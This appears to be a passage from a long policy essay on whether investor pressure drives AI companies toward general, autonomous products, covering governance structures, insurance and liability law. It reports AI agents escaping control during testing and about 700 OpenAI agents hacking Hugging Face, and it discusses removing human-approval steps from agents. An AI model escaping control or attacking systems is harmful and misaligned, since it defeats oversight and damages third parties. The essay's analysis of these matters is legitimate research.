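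RFdiffusion is also an old model to compare against. Its developers at the University of Washington released a successor, RFD4-Proteina, about five weeks before OpenAI's announcement. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) reports that RFD4-Proteina succeeds five to ten times as often as earlier models on computer benchmarks. These benchmarks must differ from OpenAI's, since five times 27.8% is more than 100%, so we can't tell which of the two new models is better. Charities paid for much of the work on RFD4-Proteina, and Nvidia helped to develop it.

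OpenAI says an internal model "matched or outperformed specialized models on many protein design tasks", as quoted in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026). This doesn't show that general models match specialised ones on every task, but a company doesn't need them to. A model that comes close to the best specialised tool in biology, law and programming could earn more than any one of those tools.

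### Do customers explain it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Even in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

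Sales on this scale are good evidence that people want what these companies make, but weaker evidence that they want generality. A software firm that uses a general model only to write code adds to the $100 billion, although a coding model might have suited it just as well. To measure demand for generality, a researcher would need to know how many kinds of task each customer uses the model for, and whether customers who use it for only one kind switch to specialised products when the price is similar.

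Some customer demand may also come from hype. Drawing on his experience helping mid-sized companies adopt AI, Stringham (2026) reports in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* that many budgets are based on press releases and the fear of falling behind, and that executives hand out chatbot licences with no plan for using them. If that is common, part of the revenue comes from the same enthusiasm that critics find in investors, and that part could disappear when the licences come up for renewal.

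The timing also weakens the customer explanation. OpenAI began training general text models in 2018, two years before it sold access to one, so revenue from customers cannot have caused that choice. At most, OpenAI could have made it because it expected customers to want such models.

Customers have not paid for everything. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 and Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. The total is about twice their combined yearly revenue at the July rate. Without investors, both companies would probably have had to train smaller models or wait longer between them. So even if customer demand can explain why the models are general, investors' money explains much of how quickly the companies developed them.

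### What the founders wanted

DeepMind and OpenAI did not need a large investor to suggest building general AI. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI lab, in 2010 to create AGI, according to StationLM's podcast summary *Digital Disruption with Geoff Nielson*. OpenAI had a similar aim when it was still funded by donations.

The founders' beliefs explain why DeepMind and OpenAI aimed at general AI, but not why those founders found funding when others may not have. Demis Hassabis pitched AGI to investors, and Peter Thiel was an early backer of both labs, as we would expect if investors were selecting founders who already wanted to build general AI.

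### Rivalry

Altman's emails to Musk, which became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, give an early example of rivalry as a motive. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed or had any shareholders, Altman wrote that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first.

Competition can make companies less careful even without outside investors. Suppose two labs, each owned entirely by its founders, sell agents that ask for approval before each important action, and each lab earns $5 billion a year. If one removes the approval steps, its agent becomes faster, and it earns $7 billion while the other earns $3 billion. If both remove them, each earns $5 billion. Whatever the other lab does, each earns $2 billion more by removing the steps. So both remove them, and end up with less safe products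 and the same profits as before.

Public statements by these companies' leaders fit this account. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, renewed their calls in September 2026 for the industry to pace AI development. It also reports that after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said it was time for the labs to coordinate. Executives who wanted to slow down but feared losing customers would make such calls, but so would executives who only wanted to look responsible, because making them requires little of them.

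Competition between countries adds to the pressure to develop AI quickly and gives governments a reason to want autonomous weapons and their own advanced models. It explains companion chatbots poorly, because it is hard to see how a chatbot that seems affectionate would give a country an advantage over its rivals.

### Companies that fund AI from their own profits

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta don't have to impress a venture firm before they can train a model. Alphabet made an operating profit of $129 billion in 2025, more than OpenAI raised in its record 2026 round, and Meta made $83 billion. In the first half of 2026, they made another $80 billion and $42 billion respectively, according to Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*. If start-ups built general systems mainly to get through their next funding round, Alphabet and Meta should have made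 different choices, but they have mostly built general systems too.

Critics can reply that these companies have shareholders too. The founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of the votes, so outside shareholders can't replace the management, but they can sell their shares. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error. That loss would push Google to hurry only if investors sold because they thought it was falling behind OpenAI, and they may instead have been punishing carelessness.

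More recent evidence suggests that shareholders want restraint, at least on spending. Stringham cites Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, in which the share who thought companies were investing too much in AI exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points. If big companies keep building general models at the same rate while their shareholders object to the spending, shareholder pressure doesn't explain well why they build them. But fund managers can object to how much companies spend and still prefer general AI to narrow tools.

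The other reply is that profitable companies have to match the products of rivals that investors funded. Google had held back its own general chatbot as too risky, but it announced Bard about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had the same owners throughout, but it now had a rival with a popular chatbot. Investors had partly funded OpenAI's work, so they may have influenced Google without owning any more of it.

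Google is therefore not a clean example of a company free from investor pressure. Its case is still informative because it built a general system before it had to respond to ChatGPT, and released one to the public afterwards. OpenAI's investors may help explain why Google released a general system, but they are a much weaker explanation for why it built one.

### Narrower and more cautious choices

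Companies with large profits also make narrow tools. Google DeepMind, for example, has a model that forecasts hurricanes. Its three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools, and human forecasters decide what to tell the public. A start-up with only this product might struggle to raise money, because few customers need hurricane forecasts. Google can pay for it out of advertising profits. Even with that freedom, Google still builds general systems such as Gemini.

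Microsoft's range of models is also mixed. The website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* lists five of the company's latest models. One transcribes speech, one makes images and one produces voices. The other two are a reasoning model and a coding model that Microsoft describes as agentic.

Microsoft's draft code, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, and they must treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if they finish the task. On humanlike design, Microsoft states that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, though it advertises its voice model as expressive.

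Microsoft's draft code of conduct shows that a large listed company can publicly put control ahead of autonomy, but not that Microsoft will give up sales to do so. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page code is meant to guide development from 2027, so customers can't yet buy a model that Microsoft trained on it. Through its stake in OpenAI, Microsoft also profits from agents built under OpenAI's rules. Anthropic, which depended on investors from the start, published a constitution for its models years earlier, so companies that fund themselves aren't the only ones to write such rules.

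### What research could settle the matter?

The simplest study would compare products before and after funding rounds. A researcher could use old manuals and archived web pages to record how many kinds of task each product handled, which actions needed a person's approval and how long the company tested each version. Suppose the share of actions needing approval fell from 60% to 35% at 50 start-ups that raised money, and from 60% to 50% at 50 similar start-ups that did not. Funding might then explain 15 points of the 25-point drop at the funded start-ups.

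Investor pressure might not explain companies' design choices at all. A company that has already decided to launch a more autonomous agent needs money for computing, so the decision could be the reason it raises funding. To learn which came first, a researcher would have to find out when the company made its plans, and product manuals don't record that.

Comparing similar companies with different owners avoids some of this problem. The ideal pair would have founders from the same lab, the same amount of computing power and the same customers, but a venture firm would own part of one company and a charity or family would own the other. OpenAI and the protein designers at the University of Washington are a bad pair because they differ in almost everything else besides who funds them.

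Chance events that change a company's funding or its contact with investors provide more useful evidence. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) examined new airline routes that made it easier for venture capitalists to visit companies they had already funded. Those companies then became more innovative and more likely to go public or be sold successfully. The investors had chosen the companies before the flights began, so that choice can't explain the change. The study is evidence that investors can change what happens inside a company, though it did not measure whether products became more general.

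Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, used falls in the stock market in the same way. Some companies withdrew their applications to go public because share prices happened to fall after they applied. Compared with them, companies that did go public produced less valuable inventions of their own, lost skilled inventors and bought more technology from outside. The same method could show whether going public makes AI companies remove approval steps or shorten safety tests, but it would need dozens of companies, and Anthropic's flotation and OpenAI's delay are only two cases. The method also relies on delays caused by chance, and Altman gave concern about AI safety as a reason for OpenAI's.

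A rougher test may soon be possible. In the Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest providers of AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. If shareholders force such a cut, researchers can see what the company gives up first. Dropping side projects such as weather models while protecting the general model would suggest that managers want generality for their own reasons, whereas shrinking the general model first would suggest that it depended on investors' money.

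Internal documents could show motives directly. The strongest evidence for investor pressure would be a plan for a narrow product, followed by an investor's objection and then a new plan for a general one. An engineering plan that described the general product before the company met the investor would be evidence against it. Lawsuits make such internal documents public, including Altman's 2015 email, and the case brought by Figure's former head of product safety may produce more. But lawyers choose documents that help their side, and companies that get sued may not be typical.

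### Which design choices does investor pressure explain?

Of the design choices that investor pressure might explain, it explains generality itself least well. DeepMind and OpenAI wanted to build general systems before they had large investors, Bloomberg wanted some generality for its own work, and Google built a general chatbot before it was willing to release one. A single model that can serve many markets also makes commercial sense, even for a company that never plans to sell shares. Investors probably increased the number and size of general systems, mostly by choosing whom to fund.

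Autonomy also appeals to customers, who save time when an agent doesn't stop to ask. Gwern's argument about competition applies no matter who owns the company.

There is a stronger case that investors influence when companies release products. The clearest example is OpenAI's first product, which the company says it built to raise more capital. But rivalry is a serious alternative explanation, as Google's rush to release Bard shows, and a competitor's launch can affect a safety team in the same way as an investor's deadline.

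A company could give a chatbot a warm, humanlike personality without any encouragement from investors, because users reward friendly chatbots with good ratings and longer conversations. Customers' needs don't explain legs on factory robots as well, because wheels would work in most factories. Investors' preferences may explain more of that choice, although the founders of these companies usually wanted to build humanoids anyway, and investors have funded wheeled ones too.

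If investors do change designs, the default settings for approval steps, where an agent waits for a person's permission, are a good place to look for evidence. A company can turn these steps off in an afternoon, but it can't turn a narrow tool into a general model in the few weeks before a funding round closes. An agent that never pauses also looks better in a demonstration.

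## Can company structure or investors themselves resist the pressure?

Company structure determines who makes design choices, but the result still depends on what those people want. Suppose Anthropic's managers want their coding agent to keep asking for approval, and most public shareholders want it to stop asking. The managers could ignore the shareholders, because the founders and an independent trust control the votes that matter. But they could just as easily ignore shareholders who wanted more approval steps.

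### What a public benefit corporation has to do

OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. The law doesn't set how much weight each should get.

Delaware law protects a decision by directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve it. If a company could either release an agent now and earn $5 billion over the next six months or spend those months testing it, the directors could choose the tests, and a shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would probably lose. The law would also protect them if they chose the release on the grounds that customers would benefit and the revenue would pay for safety research.

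Only shareholders can sue over how the directors struck the balance. They need to own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, which is about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83. Shareholders who own that much mostly bought their shares to make money. Someone the agent harmed might have a claim under other laws, but couldn't ask a court to enforce the public purpose.

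Anthropic added a trust to this legal form. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's lawyers, explains that experts in AI and ethics would gain the power over time to elect most of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

### Who controls Anthropic?

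*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes each of the five classes of shares Anthropic now has. None of them comes with a vote on products. Managers decide what to release and the board oversees them, so shareholders can affect a product only through the directors they elect.

| Holder | What it votes on | Could it stop a product? |
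| --- | --- | --- |
| The trust | Four of the seven directors | Indirectly, through those directors |
| The seven co-founders | The other three directors and most other matters, with 50.1% of the vote | Yes, but mainly because they help run the company |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | The same matters as the founders, with 49.9% between them | No, though they can sell |
| Other employees | A few limited matters | Not by voting, though they can threaten to leave |
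| Partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Not by voting, though some have contracts that give them influence |

To stop a release, a majority of the trustees would have to choose directors who would vote together to stop it. The trust can remove its directors as well as elect them, so it doesn't have to wait for their terms to end. The same steps could in principle force the company to build a narrower product, but the founders would still have to carry out the order or resign.

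The trust's majority is less secure than it looks, because it depends on all four of the trust's board seats being filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one was empty in October 2026. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust could presumably have restored its majority by filling the seat, but *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement.

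The trustees choose their own successors for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Of the four current trustees, one runs a global health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one used to chair the US Federal Reserve, and one teaches physics at Harvard. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. These trustees might be very good at noticing that managers are hiding bad news, but they would probably need outside help to judge whether a model is likely to deceive its testers.

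Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote but no right to profits. Without it they would have far less control, since Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Issuing new shares can't dilute the founders' vote. If most of the founders can't agree how to use the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shares' votes. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

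### Who can remove the trust?

An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, said that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust has since gained more power over the board, but its governing agreement is still not public. In May 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) described a "kill switch" that let a large majority of shareholders end the trust and dismiss its directors. That October, loops could not find the switch in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the unpublished agreement.

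The flotation may have changed who can overrule the trust. If the required majority is counted in the same way as a general shareholder vote, public shareholders can't reach it without the founders, who hold 50.1% of the vote. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support. Investors would then have lost most of their power over the trust, and the people it is supposed to check would have gained some.

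Employees are an awkward choice for this role. They may know more than anyone about a model's dangers, but many own shares that would fall in value if the trust delayed the model. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls such employees "superstakeholders" and expects them to care more about profit than about the social mission.

### Why protected founders may still not slow down

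Meta's example shows that founders who can outvote their investors may still choose to build general models. Taking votes away from investors gives such founders more freedom to do so. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the related point that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research but also concentrates authority in a small group.

The legal scholar Gad Weiss is more sceptical, and suggests in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that these structures may work better as advertisements for a company's commitment to safety than as ways to enforce it. One difficulty is staff pay. A company that capped what employees could earn from their shares would weaken their interest in rapid growth, but it would also struggle to hire the best researchers.

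Rivalry may be why Anthropic will take most steps to slow AI development only if the rest of the industry does too, and share votes do nothing to reduce that rivalry. Fried and Reiter expect that if a company with a guardian such as a trust gives up a profitable opportunity, companies without one will rush into it, so they doubt that one or two trusts would do society much good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The essay describes voluntary steps and proposes principles for legislation.

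Anthropic's suppliers could be harder to ignore than its shareholders. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which is more than 13 times its yearly revenue. If the board held back a major model, Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing. Some suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

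### OpenAI's foundation and the 2023 dismissal

OpenAI's non-profit foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company and that its safety committee can veto decisions related to safety. The committee could therefore stop a single release without anyone replacing a director or the chief executive. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also oversee the foundation and can act if it neglects its purpose.

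But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If the board approved a risky agent, many of the same people would have to decide, as foundation directors, whether to stop it. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. Fried also expects that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to loosen the arrangement if it made going public difficult, which would subject the structure to the investor pressure it is meant to resist.

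OpenAI's earlier board tested its power when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, and investors could not vote them out. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the directors agreed to bring Altman back. All but one of the original directors eventually left. At the time, OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so many of them stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Loyalty to Altman could also explain the revolt.

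The dismissal is good evidence that a board can't rely on legal authority when its staff have somewhere else to go. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could act on safety concerns. Fried and Reiter say the directors apparently acted at least partly because of the company's safety mission. But a law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees would also have much less reason to quit over a delayed product than over the dismissal of a popular chief executive.

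Fried and Reiter argue that guardians like these can do too much as well as too little. Their other example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed, then gave the Israeli business permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

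Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Unilever's share price also fell for other reasons, including an unpopular bid for another company's consumer health business in January 2022. And Fried has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Still, founders seem to have drawn a similar lesson. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to start their own labs, gave neither lab a guardian.

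### Do investors pay less for companies they can't control?

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, analysts thought its governance could affect the price. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and said the score could fall to 5.5 or rise to 8.5 once the filing came out. Open questions included whether the founders would get control and whether the trust would keep its status. Anthropic also asked existing shareholders to approve the founders' special share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

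Anthropic kept the trust, gave the founders control and still sold its shares for more than it had proposed. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports an expected range of $70 to $78 a share and a final price of $83. The banks bought all 147 million extra shares they had an option on, bringing the total to 1.127 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The shares fell back to around $83 on the second day before closing at $88.91.

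These prices rule out a discount large enough to spoil the sale, but not a smaller one. If investors saw a 5% chance that the trust would one day block a product and cost the company 40% of its value, they should pay 2% less, or about $1.70 a share. Nobody could detect a discount that small in the price of a share that gained 17% on its first day. Anthropic's revenue multiple is lower than Harvey's or Cognition's, but differences in growth alone could explain that.

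Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Shares in companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Early investors may have paid too little because they disliked the weak voting rights, then gained when the price corrected. Or the most promising founders may be the ones who can insist on keeping control.

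Alphabet has two kinds of listed shares with the same claim on profits, one with a vote and one without, and they usually trade within about 1% of each other. A vote is worth little to outside shareholders when the founders can outvote them anyway. Companies that investors badly want to own can therefore probably protect themselves from investor pressure at little cost. A small start-up running out of money has much less power to insist on terms that limit investors' votes, and it may need that protection most.

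### Shareholder votes and venture firms' promises

Investors could also ask for more caution. In February 2024, a proposal from the AFL-CIO, an American union federation, for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won 37.5% of the vote. A similar proposal at Netflix that year won about 43%, and one at Microsoft in December 2023, on misinformation from generative AI, won about 21%. All three failed, and none would have made a company narrow a product or add approval steps, because they were only proposals for reports.

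Shareholder proposals that go further may never reach a vote, because American rules let companies exclude those about ordinary business, which can include product design. Most proposals that do reach a vote are only advisory. Founder control also makes proposals harder to pass. If 70% of the ordinary votes at Anthropic backed a proposal and the founders' special share opposed it, the proposal would get about 35% of the total.

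Venture firms have more influence over young companies because they can refuse to fund them. In November 2023 more than 35 firms, including General Catalyst, signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI that the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs had written. They agreed to encourage start-ups to forecast risks and to audit and test their products. But a founder who doesn't want to do this can go to a firm that didn't sign. Without a record of deals that the signatories turned down or changed, we can't tell whether the commitments affected any product.

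A company would have more reason to keep a promise if investors paid in stages. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, and paid $2.5 billion of that at Anthropic's IPO. An investor in a robotics company could similarly withhold half the money until an outside laboratory had tested the emergency stop.

Fried and Reiter cite Weiss's warning that venture capitalists may use the same method, staged funding, to make a company treat safety as less important. An investor who wants safety tests also risks losing the deal to one who doesn't. AMD's conditions help it sell chips, but a safety condition may bring the investor no direct benefit.

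### Insurers

Insurers have a stronger financial reason to care about accidents because they pay for them. By November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from some business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

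These exclusions may slightly favour narrow tools, because traditional software that marks shadows on X-rays could fall outside the definition of generative AI, while a general chatbot would not. But an insurer that excludes all generative AI treats an agent that asks for approval the same as one that never does. The customer bears the loss either way and gets no discount for choosing the safer setting.

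Insurance would do more to counter the pressure if its price depended on the agent's design. Suppose a shop can save £30,000 a year in staff time by letting its refund agent pay customers without a clerk's approval. If its insurance would then cost £40,000 more a year, the shop will keep the approval step. The agent's developer would also have a reason to make that step work well, since shops would be paying for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which raised $15 million in 2025, is trying something like this by testing agents against a published standard and offering insurance based on the results.

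Insurers need records of past accidents to set such prices, and AI agents have existed for only a few years. Insurers also cap payouts. A £10 million cap gives an insurer no more reason to prevent a £10 billion loss than a £10 million one, so insurance suits everyday mistakes, such as errors with refunds, better than rare catastrophes.

### Investors who wanted safe AI

Some early investors in Anthropic cared more about safety than most venture firms do. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research on AI risk for years, led Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021. The next year, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder also gave money to AI safety, invested about $500 million. Anthropic studied safety by building general models, so even these investors added to the supply of general AI. When FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold its Anthropic shares to repay creditors,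 and the largest buyer was a fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, made resistance to commercial pressure part of its pitch. It said it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect its work from short-term demands. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, so they were evidently willing to wait for revenue, at least from a company that promised a product as general as superintelligence.

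## Can law and public money change what investors reward?

In the earlier example, a 3% chance of becoming worth $100 billion made the general company worth $3 billion, while the narrow company was worth $0.8 billion. A government could shrink that gap by punishing false claims, making success more expensive, slower or less likely, or spending public money on narrow tools.

| Measure | What it would do to a valuation | Status on 5 December 2026 |
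| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalties for AI washing | Remove value that rests on false claims | In use |
| Statement of risks to the public | Show investors costs they may have missed | Proposed |
| EU product liability rules | Add costs after an injury | Apply from 9 December |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Add costs and force changes to testing | Filed 16 November, undecided |
| Aguirre's liability plan | Add very large costs for general, capable agents | Proposed |
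| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Add costs before release | Enforceable since 2 August |
| California's companion chatbot law | Reduce the time people spend on an app | In force since 1 January |
| Public contracts and grants | Raise a narrow company's revenue, or replace its investors | In use, on a small scale |

### Penalties for false claims

In March 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers for AI washing. Delphia paid $225,000 after saying it used its clients' data in an AI that helped pick investments. The SEC found that it did not have this ability. Global Predictions, which called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

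Those firms misled people looking for financial advice. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors brought a case closer to the venture market, charging the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that the founder told investors the app used AI to complete purchases, although workers in the Philippines completed them by hand.

Such cases could reduce the generality premium if investors are paying for abilities that don't exist. They could also lead founders to make products more autonomous. A founder who can no longer pretend that software works alone has to either describe it more modestly or make it work alone. If investors pay more for autonomy, the second option is more attractive.

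Most promises about general AI are also hard to punish. A regulator can prove that a founder lied about what a product did last year, but not that AGI won't arrive in 2030. American law protects many forecasts that listed companies make with proper warnings. That protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so SpaceX and Anthropic had extra reason to be careful in their prospectuses.

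The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). But WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the agency's enforcement actions of all kinds continued to decline, to 348 in the year to September, worth about $1.1 billion. The law firm adds that the SEC's leaders want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities.

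### A second prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words on risk, about 30% of the document, though Mowshowitz found the passages on human extinction brief. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the warnings for describing harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic.

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, suggests that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. The new statement would explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

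Knowing how much customers spend on checking an AI agent's work could change an investor's valuation of the company that sells it. Suppose an agent saves a customer $100,000 a year in wages, but the customer has to spend $60,000 a year checking its work. The agent is then worth at most $40,000 a year to that customer, and an investor who ignores the checking will overestimate what the company can charge. But if the agent harms strangers who can't make the company pay, an investor who cares only about returns has no reason to lower the valuation because of that harm.

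The statement would not always favour narrow tools either. The examples come from a register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti compiled with the charity Oxfam, and two of them involve programs that did a single job. A fraud-detection program wrongly flagged a person in the Netherlands, and a Polish doctor's skills declined because the doctor relied on an algorithm.

### Liability in Europe

The EU's new product liability rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

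The rules treat software as a product. They cover death, injury and damage to property, and injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, according to a European Parliament summary. Someone injured by a falling household robot could claim, and perhaps so could someone who became ill after months of using a companion chatbot. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The shop whose agent paid out too many refunds would have to rely on its contract to recover the money.

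These rules apply equally to an X-ray tool that misses a tumour and a general chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. A general product can hurt people in more ways, so its maker should expect more claims, but the rules don't add a penalty for generality.

The rules would not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. OpenAI was still testing the models and had not put them on the market, and only individuals can claim under the rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) says recent incidents have intensified a debate about who should pay when a system causes harm before its release.

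The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025 to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new law. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and wants the law to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

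Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. His version would apply based on one dangerous ability, so it could cover a narrow hacking program but not a general assistant that can't hack.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, and that in the weeks before the attack it missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

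California argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the public at large. It also argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety measures, which would break the state's law against unfair competition. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices the state calls risky. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

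Investors will find it hard to estimate the cost of the case. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents and $25 billion if it counted ten million misled customers. The profits at stake are just as uncertain, since OpenAI has been losing money.

In the state's suit against OpenAI, an order to change how the company tests its models may matter more than the penalties. The order could require isolated computers and constant monitoring, which would slow testing without making the models less general. The state blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. If that is right, the suit targets haste, which may come from pressure by rivals as well as investors.

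### Aguirre's proposal

Anthony Aguirre would tie liability to design much more directly. His plan in *Keep the Future Human* applies the strictest rules to systems that are at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. Their developers would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody had been careless, as companies that transport explosives often do. Victims could recover the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would then divide the bill among themselves.

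A system could return to ordinary liability, under which victims usually have to prove carelessness, if it lacked one of the three properties, if it used little computing power, or if its developer could show that it was safe. The developer would have to present its case to a government agency or an approved auditor. A protein-folding program would qualify because it is narrow.

It is hard to decide what counts as narrow or passive. Aguirre would call a system passive only if it could do very little on its own even after modest changes. Few of today's models would qualify, since a two-line loop can turn a language model into an agent. Harvey's legal software has a fairly narrow job, but a product like it may run on a general model that covers much more than law. A court could call such a product narrow because of what it does, or general because of what the underlying model could do.

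The drug-design program that proposed nerve agents is narrow, so it would also remain under ordinary liability. Aguirre partly addresses this in a separate plan for regulation, which would put an expert virology system in a stricter category even if it were narrow and passive.

### How large would the costs have to be?

The general company would be worth no more than the narrow one only if its success added about $73 billion in costs. That would leave $27 billion, and a 3% chance of $27 billion is worth $0.8 billion.

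Liability is unlikely to change what investors reward, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a successful company is worth $100 billion and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. If it had to pay in full, its expected liability would be $100 billion, equal to its whole value. In practice, the disaster would bankrupt the company, so shareholders would lose $100 billion and the victims would bear the other $900 billion.

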